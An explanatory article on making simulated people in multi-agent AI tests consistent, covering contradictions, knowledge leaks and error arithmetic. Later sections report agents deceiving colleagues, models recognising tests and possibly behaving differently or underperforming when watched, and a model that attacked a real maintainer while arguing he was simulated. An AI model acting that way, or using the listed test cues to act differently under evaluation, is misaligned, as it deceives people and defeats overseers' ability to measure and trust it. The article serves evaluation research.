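# Keeping simulated people consistent when several AI agents deal with them

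## What are simulated people in AI tests, and why are several agents harder to face than one?

In a test of an AI system, a simulated person is an invented customer, colleague, supplier or manager whose messages come from a language model or a script. Evaluators use them mostly to test AI agents, which are language models that act through tools, for example by sending email, editing files or changing an order in a database. Office work consists largely of dealing with other people, so a test of an agent that does office work needs people in it.

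The agent under test is the one whose behaviour the evaluators want to measure. Everything that reaches it comes from the simulator, the software and models that produce the inboxes, calendars, database replies and simulated people. An agent's view is everything that has reached it so far, including emails, chats, meeting notes and tool results. The best-known tests have only one agent under test, and therefore one view. With several agents, a simulated person has to look like the same human in every view, even after the agents share what they have seen.

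### Why evaluators invent people

The most obvious reason to test with simulated people is cost. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a suite of simulated users for a commercial chat agent that costs $0.17 per full cycle. Human evaluators would cost an estimated 6,272 times as much for the same work, or a little over $1,000 per cycle. The exact ratio depends on the wages assumed, but few teams would pay close to that much for a test they want to run every day.

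Repetition matters about as much. A language model can play the same customer from the same instructions as often as the evaluators like, and *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a set of customer-service tasks, uses this to measure reliability. Its metric, pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task. If the agent succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate for that task is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, and the metric is the average of these estimates over all tasks. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed about 61% of the retail tasks in a single attempt, but its chance of succeeding eight times out of eight was about 25%. Measuring this takes at least 920 conversations (115 retail tasks, eight times each), and the customer in each task must want the same thing every time.

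Simulated people are also useful in safety tests. These tests often check whether an agent lies, pressures people or leaks private information, and nobody is hurt when the agent misbehaves toward an invented manager.

### Three ways to supply a person

Evaluators can write a person's messages before the test starts, let a model write them live, or put a real human at the keyboard.

Writing the material in advance gives the most control. For *SlackBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026), humans acting as project leads and coding agents posing as research assistants carried out research projects together in a Slack workspace. The researchers then exported around 3,000 messages, rewrote the ones that sounded too much like AI and corrected invented details against the project's code. Humans wrote 35.0% of the messages outright and substantially rewrote another 35.2%, roughly 2,100 messages in total.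 *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) uses a program that first generates a company's employees, projects and dated history as one linked graph, then renders mail, chat and calendars from it, so that different employees' inboxes agree.

A script has no answer to a question its writer did not foresee. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the agents read-only tools, so nobody in the workspace ever has to reply to them.

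A model that writes a simulated person's replies live makes up an answer when nobody has supplied one. Hsu and Lu (2026), in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, limit this with what they call a disclosure gate. They took eighteen retail tasks from τ-bench and stored each customer's facts as separate fields, which the gate releases one at a time and only when the agent asks. After a first batch of runs, they found that eight of the eighteen task descriptions differed from the originals, always on the customer's side, and they re-ran 384 trials.

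In this literature, real humans serve mainly as a standard of comparison for simulated ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment that replaces τ-bench's simulated customers with human users on 165 tasks and keeps the agent and the scoring the same. The subtitle of *Lost in Simulation* (2026) states its conclusion that simulated users are unreliable proxies for human users.

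### From customers to colleagues

Researchers simulated users long before language models could hold a conversation. Maiorano distinguishes three generations of simulated users: programs that followed an agenda by fixed rules, neural networks trained on recorded dialogues, and today's language models with a persona. A persona is a fixed description of someone's traits, history, role and way of writing.

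τ-bench belongs to the last generation. GPT-4 played the customer from a short instruction. One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions; she is in debt, sad and very brief. The model received that instruction and the conversation so far. It never received the agent's tool calls, much as a caller never sees the clerk's screen. At the end a program compared the shop's database with the one correct outcome, a method that works only if the customer's wishes leave a single outcome open. Yao and colleagues noticed that if an instruction left out the preferred payment method, the customer might choose differently from one run to the next. They ran each retail task more than 40 times to find such gaps.

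Half a year later, *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) put simulated people in an office. Its invented software firm had a chat server and 17 employees besides the agent, and 41 of its 175 tasks involved simulated colleagues. Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the whole staff, working only from each colleague's profile (name, role, responsibilities, projects, chat channels) and whatever the agent wrote in chat. Most exchanges used a few hundred tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and cost at most $0.024.

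In one task, the agent has to arrange a meeting between Emily Zhou, who is free on Wednesday and Thursday, and Liu Qiang, who is free only on Thursday. It goes back and forth between them and proposes Thursday at 10:30, which both accept. Neither colleague needs to know what the other said, because the agent passes all the information between them.

The colleagues also had no past with the agent. According to the project's description, reproduced in the open-source catalogue Ecosyste.ms, each task is a separate software container with its own files for the colleagues in it. Hua and Lian (2026), in *WorkWorlds*, point out that each task creates or resets its environment, so the tasks share no company state. Emily Zhou therefore remembered nothing from one task to the next.

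Xu and colleagues went through an early version of all 41 tasks and found only one run in which the role-play had caused a problem, because of an ambiguous prompt. It is not clear whether they looked for disagreements between colleagues. As an example of an agent's poor social skills, they describe an exchange in which the colleague Alex recommends talking to Chen Xinyi from "our frontend team". The paper's staff list has her as human resources manager, though that task's files may have given her another job. The mismatch matters little to an agent that exists for one task, but it might matter to an agent that had discussed recruitment with her the day before.

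Later workplace tests mostly changed what exists before the task begins. Hua and Lian reconstructed a pharmaceutical company from a real firm's records. For each test, they fix a version of the company's materials, a date and an employee's position. The position and date determine what the agent can open. In their public sample world, for example, an employee in a quality role cannot see an approval record until the day it takes effect. Agents met 76.7% of the grading criteria when given a handful of files an expert had picked for the task, but 68.0% when given everything the employee could see.

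That work gives the agent a company with a history, whereas Hsu and Lu changed the live conversations. They split τ-bench's service desk among six simulated specialists, each of whom answers only within one area and sees neither the customer's conversation nor the other specialists. All four models they tested succeeded less often than when one specialist held every tool, although for two the difference was within the margin of error. When an agent failed to get a fact it needed, the records did not show whether it had asked badly or the simulated specialist had answered wrongly.

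### Evaluation awareness

A wrong answer from a simulated person might also do damage by revealing that the situation is a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is in a test and not in real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) treat it as a capability, separate from any tendency to act on it. They asked twelve models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The score is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89.

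This makes a safety result less reliable, because a model can look safer or more dangerous than it is. It may behave well because it expects an examiner, or badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has consequences. On a test of ability, it may underperform on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, ran into this problem when it tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research. Its *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports no spontaneous sabotage by any of four Claude models in 297 scenarios. It also reports that all four could reliably tell the scenarios from real deployment data when prompted. The result may therefore mean that these models do not sabotage research, or only that they do not when they think someone is checking.

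There is some evidence that models behave more safely when they suspect a test. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% of the other hazardous episodes. This correlation doesn't establish that suspicion caused the safer behaviour, since the episodes that raised suspicion may simply have been the more blatant ones.

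Evaluators cannot rely on models to mention their suspicions. When UK AISI asked after the fact, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 raised the subject unprompted less often, in 2.3% of cases compared with 11.0%, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). Frequent mentions are also a problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model talked about the test so often that the results seemed unreliable.

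Models seem less likely to suspect a test when it is realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found signs of evaluation awareness 100 to 1,000 times as often in traditional alignment tests as in production traffic, while the rate in simulated deployments was much closer to that in production. None of these figures isolates the effect of the simulated people, so they do not show how much a simulated colleague who contradicts herself adds to a model's suspicion.

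### One person, three agents

Dana is a simulated purchasing manager. Three agents under test work with her on the same purchase: a buying agent by email, a scheduling agent by chat, and a contracts agent in meetings. The agents can also write to one another.

τ-bench's customer had an instruction and one conversation to keep straight, and the agent had a copy of the same conversation. Dana has three conversations, and each agent starts with only its own. The contracts agent can ask her something that the buying agent asked an hour earlier. The buying agent can forward her email, with her exact words and the time she sent them, and the scheduling agent can then quote it back to her in chat. None of this requires any suspicion on the agents' part. Colleagues forward and quote each other's messages all day.

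The number of places where a conflict can appear grows faster than the number of agents. With n agents, there are $2^n - n - 1$ ways to combine two or more views, which gives none for one agent, four for three agents, and 26 for five. A cross-agent contradiction occurs when a statement fits each view on its own but conflicts with another statement once two agents pool what they have.

A small calculation shows how easily contradictions arise. Suppose Dana's persona leaves some preference open, and a model that plays her afresh in each conversation would answer "yes" nine times in ten. One agent that asks once has no second answer to compare. If each agent asks once, two agents get matching answers with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, and three with probability $0.9^3 + 0.1^3 = 0.73$. The nine-in-ten figure is made up, but the same mechanism is behind τ-bench's missing payment method.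 The two answers in τ-bench came in separate runs and only added noise to the score, whereas Dana's come in the same run, where the agents can compare them.

One remedy is to let all of Dana's conversations draw on one memory, but she may then repeat to one agent what another told her in confidence, or lose track of who said what. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied the reverse case, a single agent that serves several users with private information and separate sessions. Across 26 models, they found that privacy breaches became more frequent as the conversations went on. They tested assistants rather than models playing a role, so the result applies to Dana only by analogy, but she has a similar task of tracking who said what and who may hear it.

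Timing is also a problem. A real purchasing manager in a meeting answers chat messages late or not at all, but a simulator can produce Dana's email, chat message and meeting remark within the same second. Unless something puts them in order, none of the three will reflect the other two.

Test software is only starting to support this arrangement. Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models, places one real model among simulated peers. *MultiPetri* (Haider, 2026) aims to extend it to several real agents that interact, but was still in development in April 2026. *Trilemma* (2026) already runs several agents in one simulated company's Slack, each limited to what its own employee can see. No published study seems to have counted how often one simulated person tells two agents different things.

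Such a count would also matter for scoring. If Dana gives the buying agent and the contracts agent different answers and each acts on the answer it got, the transcript looks like two agents failing to coordinate. Hsu and Lu could not separate the agent's mistakes from the simulated people's even in a test with a single agent. When there are several agents, the mistake may also have passed through a second one before anyone acts on it.

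## Which contradictions give a simulated person away?

A simulated person who deals with several agents has to meet two standards. Dana, the purchasing manager, is locally consistent if each agent's view, taken alone, could have come from one real person. She is jointly consistent if all the views put together could have come from one real person. Let $V_1,\dots,V_n$ be the agents' views, and let $H$ be the set of possible people, each with a complete history of what they did, knew and said. Local consistency requires that

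$$\text{for every } i \text{ there is an } h \in H \text{ that fits } V_i,$$

and joint consistency requires that

$$\text{there is an } h \in H \text{ that fits } V_1,\dots,V_n \text{ all at once.}$$

A person who fits all the views fits each of them, so joint consistency implies local consistency. Local consistency doesn't imply joint consistency, because a different person may fit each view. If Dana tells the buying agent that she joined the company in 2019 and tells the contracts agent that she joined in 2022, each agent's view fits an ordinary purchasing manager, but no single manager fits both views.

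Checking the views two at a time isn't enough either. Suppose Dana tells the buying agent that she signed the order the day after the supplier call, tells the scheduling agent that the call was on Thursday, and tells the contracts agent that she signed on Wednesday. Any two of these statements can be true together, but not all three. In *PICon*, Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) found a similar case when they interrogated simulated people with chains of follow-up questions. One of them named a spouse, said the spouse had died in 2004, and gave 2018 as the date on the marriage certificate. That person told everything to one questioner, but three questioners who each heard only one of the statements would have found no contradiction.

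The definitions refer to a real person because real people contradict themselves. Kim and colleagues put 63 human volunteers through the same interrogation, and about 6% of their answers conflicted with something they had said earlier, according to the language model that judged them. So one slip doesn't prove that Dana is artificial. One simulated person's birth year changed from 1999 to 1944, which would be much harder to explain as a real person's mistake.

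### Facts, promises and forgotten conversations

The simplest contradictions are about facts. Dana emails the buying agent, "We have $48,000 for the scanners." An hour later she tells the contracts agent in a meeting, "The scanner budget is $55,000." As with the missing payment method in τ-bench, the persona doesn't specify the budget, so the model generates a new figure in each conversation. Both figures are plausible, so the agents can only find the conflict by comparing what Dana told them.

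Kim and colleagues come closest to measuring this. They asked simulated people ten basic questions, such as their year of birth and whether they had children, then opened a fresh session and asked again. Across eight groups of personas, the average share of matching answers ranged from 31% to 92%. In the five groups that ran on Gemini 3 Flash, it ranged from 79% to 92%. Removing the randomness from the model's word choice and shuffling the questions did not reliably help. These were basic personal details, so a budget that nobody wrote down would presumably be less consistent. The experiment had one questioner and two sessions, whereas Dana has several questioners at once, but in both cases the model answers without access to the other conversations.

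Dana's words can also conflict with the state of the world. She writes, "I've put the signed quote in the shared folder," but the folder is empty. A single agent that can open the folder will catch this. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) describes a simulated phone customer who said they were turning off airplane mode but never made the tool call to do it. The phone stayed in airplane mode, and the agent still passed the task.

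Promises are different because two of them can conflict without either being false when Dana makes it. She tells the buying agent, "Send me the order and I'll sign it today." She tells the contracts agent, "I won't sign anything until legal has approved the terms," and legal needs a week. Each reply is helpful in its own conversation, and if the simulator keeps no list of Dana's promises, the model can't check a new promise against earlier ones. The two agents can find the conflict as soon as they talk to each other, but one agent alone can find it only when a promise falls due and Dana breaks it.

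Sometimes a simulated person forgets a whole conversation. On Monday Dana tells the buying agent, "Go ahead with Norvik, I've approved them." On Tuesday she asks it, "Who are Norvik?" The buying agent can notice the contradiction by itself, because both messages are in its inbox. If she asks the contracts agent instead, that agent has to learn about Monday's message from the buying agent. Dana can forget like this because a language model retains nothing from one call to the next except what the software puts back into its prompt. *Too Human to Model* (Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell, 2025) describes a thought experiment in which invented people talk once a year and, without a memory system, each year's conversation is likely to ignore all the earlier ones.

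Simulated people also lose track within a conversation, and how badly depends on what the other party says. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows*, Teja, Talur and colleagues (2026) gave simulated customers 500 errands in which they had to try options in a fixed order, for example one car model after another, until a booking succeeded. When the assistant reported only which task had succeeded or failed, the customers completed 62.8% of the errands exactly as instructed. When it repeated the details of each attempt, they completed 92.8%, because its replies contained a record of what they had already tried. If this carries over to Dana, she will be more forgetful with a terse agent than with one that restates everything, and the two agents may form quite different opinions of her.

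### Knowing too much

A knowledge leak occurs when a simulated person reveals something they could not have learned inside the scenario. For example, the supplier's lawyer tells the contracts agent in confidence, "We would accept $42,000." Dana, who was not on that thread, writes to the buying agent, "Push them, I think they'd go to 42." The buying agent takes this for a shrewd guess. The contracts agent knows the figure was confidential but has not seen Dana's email. The two agents can detect the leak only by comparing what they have each seen.

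Leaks happen because the simulator has to know everything that goes on in the scenario, and the simplest way to build it is to hand all of this to the model that plays Dana. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, measured the result in 480 short scenes. Each scene has a twin that differs only in a hidden fact, such as which object is in which room. Zhang takes the share of replies that name the scene's own fact and subtracts the share that name the twin's, so lucky guesses cancel out. In scenes with invented characters, 11 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) scored as follows:

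| What the character could not perceive | Use of it beyond guessing (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Speech out of earshot | 74.7 |
| Private messages to others | 72.0 |
| Hidden actions | 60.6 |
| Speech in a language the character does not know | 35.6 |

Little of this leak comes from models misunderstanding what a character can perceive. When Zhang asked them, outside the role, whether the character could perceive the event, most answered correctly, and the leak was just as large in the scenes where they did. *CHARM* (2026), a test of role-played characters from different cultures, also distinguishes recognising the limits of a character's knowledge from keeping to them. Zhang suggests that the leak occurs because models were trained on a great deal of fiction, in which the author tells the reader what the characters failed to notice. A model that writes every character's lines is always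 in the author's position, and Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) warn in *Is this the real life?* that such simulations diverge from real conversation for this reason.

Five of the six proprietary models that Zhang tested rarely leaked. The exception, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reached 35.8 points in one condition. But a model that rarely leaked with one prompt format could leak more with another. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 21 points when Zhang changed the system prompt, character sheet, scene layout and question. Dana may therefore start giving away secrets when a new version of a simulator changes the prompt format.

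Giving every character the same memory can make leaks more common. In *Staying In Character*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked a model playing characters from eight novels multiple-choice questions, including some the character could not have answered. With no memory system, the model correctly declined 38.2% of the unanswerable questions. When it could search the whole book, it declined only 10.0%. Searching also raised its score on the answerable questions from 36.4% to 63.8%, so an evaluator who checked only whether Dana gets her facts right would see an improvement.

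A simulated person can also give themselves away by mentioning an event before it happens. On Wednesday Dana tells the scheduling agent, "Not Friday, the warehouse will still be flooded." On Thursday she tells it, "You won't believe this, the warehouse has flooded." The agent has no reason to suspect the Wednesday message until Thursday, when it can notice the contradiction on its own. This can happen when the simulator's prompt lists the events planned for the week.

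*TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) is a test for characters who know things too early. It has 10,895 questions for 14 characters from four series of novels, each fixed at one moment in the story, such as Harry Potter in his first year at school. The questions cover future events, past events the character missed, past events the character attended, and general knowledge of the past. The prompt told the model not to mention anything later than the chosen moment. On a sample of 600 questions, GPT-4o stayed within the character's knowledge on 46% of questions about future events, 74% about missed events and 90% about attended events.

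GPT-4o is several generations old, and it learned the plots of these novels in training. Dana's company exists only in the simulator, so a model can learn the company's future only from the prompt. That makes this kind of leak easier to prevent for her than for Harry Potter.

### Places, voices and witnesses

Messages can give a simulated person away when they imply that she is in two places at once. Suppose that at 10:15 Dana says to the contracts agent across a meeting table, "Let's go through clause four," and also writes to the scheduling agent, "Just boarding, back online at noon." This can happen when the chat software has no record that she is in a meeting. The matching times alone prove little, because people do answer chat messages in meetings, but she can't be both at the table and boarding. Each agent would normally need to see what Dana told the other to notice the contradiction,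 though a scheduling agent with access to her calendar might notice it without that.

Voice is harder to judge. Dana emails the buying agent, "I should be grateful for the revised quotation at your earliest convenience." She writes to the scheduling agent in chat, "yep send it over, ur a star." Many real managers write both ways. Kim and colleagues left speaking style out of their test because tone naturally varies with the setting. Tang and colleagues treat it as a failure when a character sounds the same in every situation, which they call stylistic monotony.

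Dana is more likely to give herself away through something that people carry from one channel to another. She might use British spelling in email and American spelling in chat, or write fluent English in one and halting English in the other. A likely cause is a separate prompt for each channel, combined with a persona that lists her traits but includes no samples of her writing. Only agents that pool messages from two channels can notice. (Persona drift, the gradual loss of a personality during one long conversation, is a different problem, and one agent can see it alone.)

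Other simulated people can contradict Dana too. After Tuesday's meeting, she tells the contracts agent, "We settled on two deliveries." Omar from the warehouse, who was also there, tells it, "One delivery, in May." An agent that talks to both of them can notice the contradiction by itself, but if they talk to different agents, those agents have to compare what they heard. The simulator may have given the models playing Dana and Omar the fact that a meeting took place but not its outcome, so each model generated its own.

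The nearest evidence comes from *OrgForge* (Flynt, 2026), in which a model wrote five kinds of company document about the same technical incident, working from the same brief. When the model wrote each document separately, the overlap in the people, components and ticket numbers they mentioned averaged 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. When it could read the earlier documents first, the overlap rose to 0.85. These figures cover only ten incidents, and two documents can mention different people without contradicting each other, so the figures are weak evidence of how often Dana and Omar would disagree. They do show that accounts written separately from the same facts tend to diverge.

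### Agreeing with whoever spoke last

When the buying agent asks Dana, "Two-year warranty, right?", she says, "Yes, two," but when the contracts agent asks, "Five years, then?", she says, "Yes, five." If the simulator has no warranty on record, the model can base its answer only on the question, which already contains one. Zeng and colleagues imagine a cautious character who adopts a new technology because an acquaintance tells him, "You've already seen how well it works. Remember?", although the character has no such memory.

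*ARGUS* (2026) includes a check that fails a simulated customer who says yes when the agent asks them to confirm an email address that is not in the scenario. *Revealing and Mitigating the Challenge of Detecting Character Knowledge Errors* (2024) divides the errors in questions put to a role-played character into two types. Known-knowledge errors misstate something the character knows and could correct. Unknown-knowledge errors refer to something beyond the character's understanding, so the character should respond with confusion or a refusal. A wrong warranty in a question is a known-knowledge error if Dana's persona states the right one. Otherwise, the model has to recognise that Dana has not decided yet, or decide for her and remember the choice.

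A single agent could catch Dana by asking the same question twice in different words. Several agents can catch her without trying to. If they disagree about the warranty, they are likely to ask her about it, each in its own way. When she confirms both versions, the agents have a reason to compare her answers on the exact point where she contradicted herself.

### What researchers have counted

Published lists of errors mostly concern one simulated customer in one conversation, and contradictions are not prominent in them. Jain and Sandhu divide the failures of simulated customers into 19 kinds in four families. In 2,618 conversations, they recorded 480 cases of customers giving information before the agent asked for it and 134 of customers departing from their goal. Self-contradiction is one of the 19 kinds, but none of their 2,141 test criteria covered it. This may be because each criterion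 had to quote a supporting passage from the customer's instructions, which cannot list everything a customer might improvise.

*From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025), a test of agents that search hospital records, gives a breakdown of the errors that forced its evaluators to repeat a conversation:

| Error by the simulated user | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Leaving out a condition | 41.8% |
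| Ending the conversation too early | 19.5% |
| Departing from the instructions | 15.6% |
| Wrong style, such as AI-like phrases | 15.4% |
| Everything else, including knowledge leaks and wrong confirmations | 7.7% |

A customer with one errand and one page of instructions has little opportunity to contradict anything, so such customers can't show that contradictions are rare. Characters with more freedom seem to contradict themselves more often. In a bachelor's thesis, *Changing the Narrative*, Verberne (2026) counted six types of error by hand in 180 conversations with a game character played by one model. Plain contradiction was the most common, ahead of the character taking several turns in a row.

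Evaluators also cannot rely on the agent's score to reveal a faulty customer. In Jain and Sandhu's tests, the customer committed a violation in 24.4% of the conversations in which the agent succeeded. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, therefore checks the simulated caller separately for five types of error, including repeating a request that the agent has already carried out.

Conflicting facts, forgotten steps and knowledge leaks have been measured, but only in single conversations or repeated sessions. The only evidence for false confirmations is a share of that 7.7%, and the only evidence for disagreeing witnesses is Flynt's documents. Incompatible promises, presence in two places and mismatched voices across channels are inferences from how simulators work.

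### How quickly conflicts add up

Even a small error rate can produce a contradiction in most runs of a test. Suppose $n$ agents each ask Dana about the same $k$ facts, and each answer departs from the simulator's record with probability $e$. Assume also that the errors are independent and that two wrong answers never coincide. With two or more agents, the views then agree only if all $nk$ answers are right, so the chance of at least one disagreement is

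$$1-(1-e)^{nk}.$$

With a hypothetical error rate of 2%, five agents and ten facts, the chance of at least one error is $1-0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. With two agents, it would be 33%.

A disagreement does no harm until somebody sees it. Let $c$ be the chance that the agents compare notes on a given fact. The chance that they come across at least one disagreement is

$$1-\left[1-c\left(1-(1-e)^n\right)\right]^k.$$

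The 64% falls to about 9% if the agents compare notes on one fact in ten, and to 39% if they compare notes on half the facts. Agents that can search each other's messages might come closer to the higher figure, but they might not conclude anything from what they find.

The assumed 2% is roughly in line with the little evidence available. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a test of agents that have to consult their user, reports that a manual review found 4 wrong replies among 312 from its simulated user, or 1.3%. At that rate, the first formula gives a 48% chance of a disagreement with five agents and ten facts. The best group in Kim and colleagues' repeated sessions gave matching answers 92% of the time. If both answers have to be right for them to match, then $(1-e)^2=0.92$ and $e$ is about 4%, which raises the chance of a disagreement to 88%. These are rough indications at best, because the two studies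 define errors differently and neither involved several agents.

The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that errors are independent. Allowing wrong answers to coincide by chance makes almost no difference, since the probability that all five agents get a wrong answer about the same fact is $0.02^5$, or about three in a billion. The result changes much more when the errors have a common cause. In each row below, 2% of answers are wrong on average, and five agents ask about ten facts.

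| How the errors arise | Chance of a disagreement | Chance that agents see one, comparing one fact in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 64% | 9% |
| All on one fact of the ten, which is wrong 20% of the time | 67% | 7% |
| All in one run out of ten, where 20% of answers are wrong | 10% | 5% |
| As the same wrong answer to every agent | 0% | 0% |

The second row shows the pattern to expect when the persona leaves out one fact, and adding that fact would fix the whole problem. In the third row, something breaks for an entire run, perhaps because the software has lost Dana's memory. Nine runs in ten are clean, but the tenth contains about ten wrong answers and is probably useless.

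In the last row, the agents all have the same false information, which looks like success. In Flynt's experiment with company documents, letting the model read its earlier documents made them agree with each other more, but their accuracy against the original brief only rose from 0.53 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1. Flynt uses the term "consistent hallucination" for cases where the model invents something in one document and repeats it in the next. If Dana gives all five agents the same invented budget, their notes will match, and the error will come out when one of them opens the finance department's spreadsheet.

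## Do agents notice, and what do they conclude?

Suppose Dana gives the contracts agent a figure for the scanner budget, and the buying agent then forwards an email from her with a different figure. The contracts agent can explain the conflict in at least three ways: Dana is part of a test, the buying agent altered the email, or Dana misremembered the number. The first explanation is correct, but the third is best for the evaluators because the test can continue. If the agent suspects a test, it may behave differently. If it suspects the buying agent, the two may stop cooperating over what is really a fault in the simulator.

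No published experiment seems to have varied a simulated person's consistency and recorded which explanation the agents chose. The available evidence comes from tests in which agents became suspicious for other reasons, or for several reasons at once.

### Five agents in one company

The most detailed evidence comes from *Trilemma*, which simulates one morning in a company's Slack workspace. Five employees each have a personal AI agent that reads and writes messages from that employee's account, and one model runs all five agents. The team has half an hour to staff two projects, and the two data scientists, Alice and Carol, must take one each. Bob, an engineer, is on one of the projects, and both women refuse to work with him because he has harassed them. Their agents learn this from private messages that the researchers planted before the run. In these messages, Alice and Carol each confide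 in friends at the company, but not in each other. The agent of Dan, the product manager, keeps asking what the real obstacle is.

An agent in this position has to mislead its colleagues, reveal a secret, refuse to explain, or give in. Across seven open-weight models, 135 of the 140 agents acting for Alice and Carol tried to avoid Bob, and 107 of those 135 gave a false or misleading reason.

The agents under test write nearly everything that appears under the employees' names during a run. The employees only hand over the job and later ask how it went. George, a colleague outside the team who asks Alice for a meeting in one version of the scenario, follows a script. The friends, Emily and Fiona, appear only in the planted messages, except in one version where Emily has her own agent. For the other versions, the paper does not explain who would reply if an agent wrote to either of them.

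*Trilemma* therefore has no exact equivalent of Dana, since the simulator writes Dana's words and they reach several agents. The closest is Mary, the manager who oversees the work. Several agents can write to her privately, but an agent under test also replies on her behalf, and it can look up everything in her account.

### Agents that suspected a test

The researchers ran the scenario ten times with each of the seven models, for a total of 350 agents. Another model then searched each agent's written reasoning for sentences that treat the world as built for the agent. This took several passes because the agents at this company, and the colleagues who answer them, really are AI assistants. For example, "I'm event-driven" correctly describes an assistant that starts work when a message arrives. The search found 3,768 sentences, but only 1,417 still qualified after a check of their context.

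On this measure, 90 agents (26%) treated the situation, the people or the data as constructed. Another 38 (11%) noticed only how the environment ran, mostly that the clock moved forward with each tool call. DeepSeek V4 Flash suspected a test in 74% of its roles and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 68%, while no other model went above 18%. Agents noticed these things even though the researchers had asked leading models to check the raw output for signs of a test.

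Of the 90 suspicious agents, 73 reasoned about what the test was for, and 58 doubted the people, the world or the data. These doubters often attributed an odd detail to whoever had written the scenario. One of Mary's agents wondered whether the environment had "pre-seeded" her response. One of Dan's agents saw a message whose author appeared as the code UY61184OQ9B and thought the code might be a quirk of the simulation. Dan's agents account for 23 of the 58.

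Those 58 agents are the closest we have to a count of suspicions that a contradictory person might cause. But the figure combines doubts about people, such as a badly written colleague, with doubts about data, such as an odd timestamp, and the researchers did not break it down by cause.

Suspicion made no large difference to deception. Of the 41 agents for Alice and Carol that suspected a test, 34 (83%) gave a false or misleading reason, compared with 66 of the 89 (74%) that showed no awareness of a simulation. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 6 percentage points less deception among the suspicious agents to 23 points more, and it would be wider if it accounted for some agents coming from the same run. Suspicion therefore probably did not make agents much more honest, but it might have made them somewhat less so. The two DeepSeek models accounted for 31 of the 41 suspicious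 agents, so it is hard to separate the effect of suspicion from those models' habits. In the robot test SayDo, by contrast, suspicion was associated with safer behaviour.

### What else sets off suspicion

A study with a simulated crew gives a more specific list of cues. Habdank (2026), in *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, put a single agent in charge of the life-support systems of a simulated lunar base. In early versions, agents worked out that the base was a simulation, and they reported what had given it away:

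- The four crew members had placeholder names.
- Two readings within one shift carried the same time, as if the clock had stopped.
- Timestamps counted up from zero instead of showing a date.
- On the first shift, the equipment readings were all zero because the plant had never run.
- The sensor names and reporting conventions matched a known simulator.

Crew members also sometimes vanished briefly from their compartments, which is about the closest example on this list to a person contradicting themselves.

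Habdank corrected these faults by giving the crew the names of living astronauts and moving the clock forward slightly with each tool call. The clock change may create a new cue, because many agents in *Trilemma* noticed that the clock moved with each tool call.

Judging only by the agents' written reports, the corrections seemed to work. The reports used the word "simulation" or a close relative in only three of 672 episodes, and never before the attack that the study was testing. But some models also return a record of their reasoning. In these records, Grok 4.7 used such a word before the attack in 54 of 72 episodes, compared with 11 of 140 for its predecessor, Grok 4.6. In 52 of the 54, it did so on the first shift. The agent knew the crew only through readings such as their location, activity and vital signs, so they had hardly had a chance to contradict anything by then. Models can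 evidently suspect a simulation from the start, and making Dana perfectly consistent would not prevent that.

How often a model suspects a simulation also depends heavily on the setting. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute gave eight models 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and read their full reasoning (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). Most models considered, in a majority of runs, whether internet services such as GitHub were simulated. All except GPT-6 Astra stated more often that the services were real than that they were simulated, and the same run often contained both statements. GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 24%, and the others in less than 10%.

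On Habdank's lunar base, GPT-6 Astra used a simulation word before the attack in 1 of 33 episodes. Habdank counted keywords in records that may be summaries, whereas Järviniemi and colleagues had the complete reasoning and looked for statements about tool results. Even allowing for these different measures, the gap between 3% and 89% is a reason not to assume that either rate applies to an office. A cybersecurity challenge may legitimately contain imitation websites, so a model has good reason to consider the possibility of simulation there.

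The institute's work also shows that a model can describe a real person as simulated. It began with an incident in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model taking a test with access to the real internet, attacked the maintainer of a real software project and referred to its targets as "personas". The researchers later recreated the situation without internet access and asked several models whether the maintainer was real. The models often argued that the maintainer must be a planted character because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file.

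Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, and every one they found in the models' answers favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They see this as evidence of motivated reasoning, because that conclusion would allow Mythos 5 to carry on with the attack. If they are right, an agent may call Dana fake because it has found a real flaw in her, or because it is about to do something a real Dana would object to. Evaluators can therefore learn little about her consistency from the number of such remarks unless they know how often the same model says this about real people.

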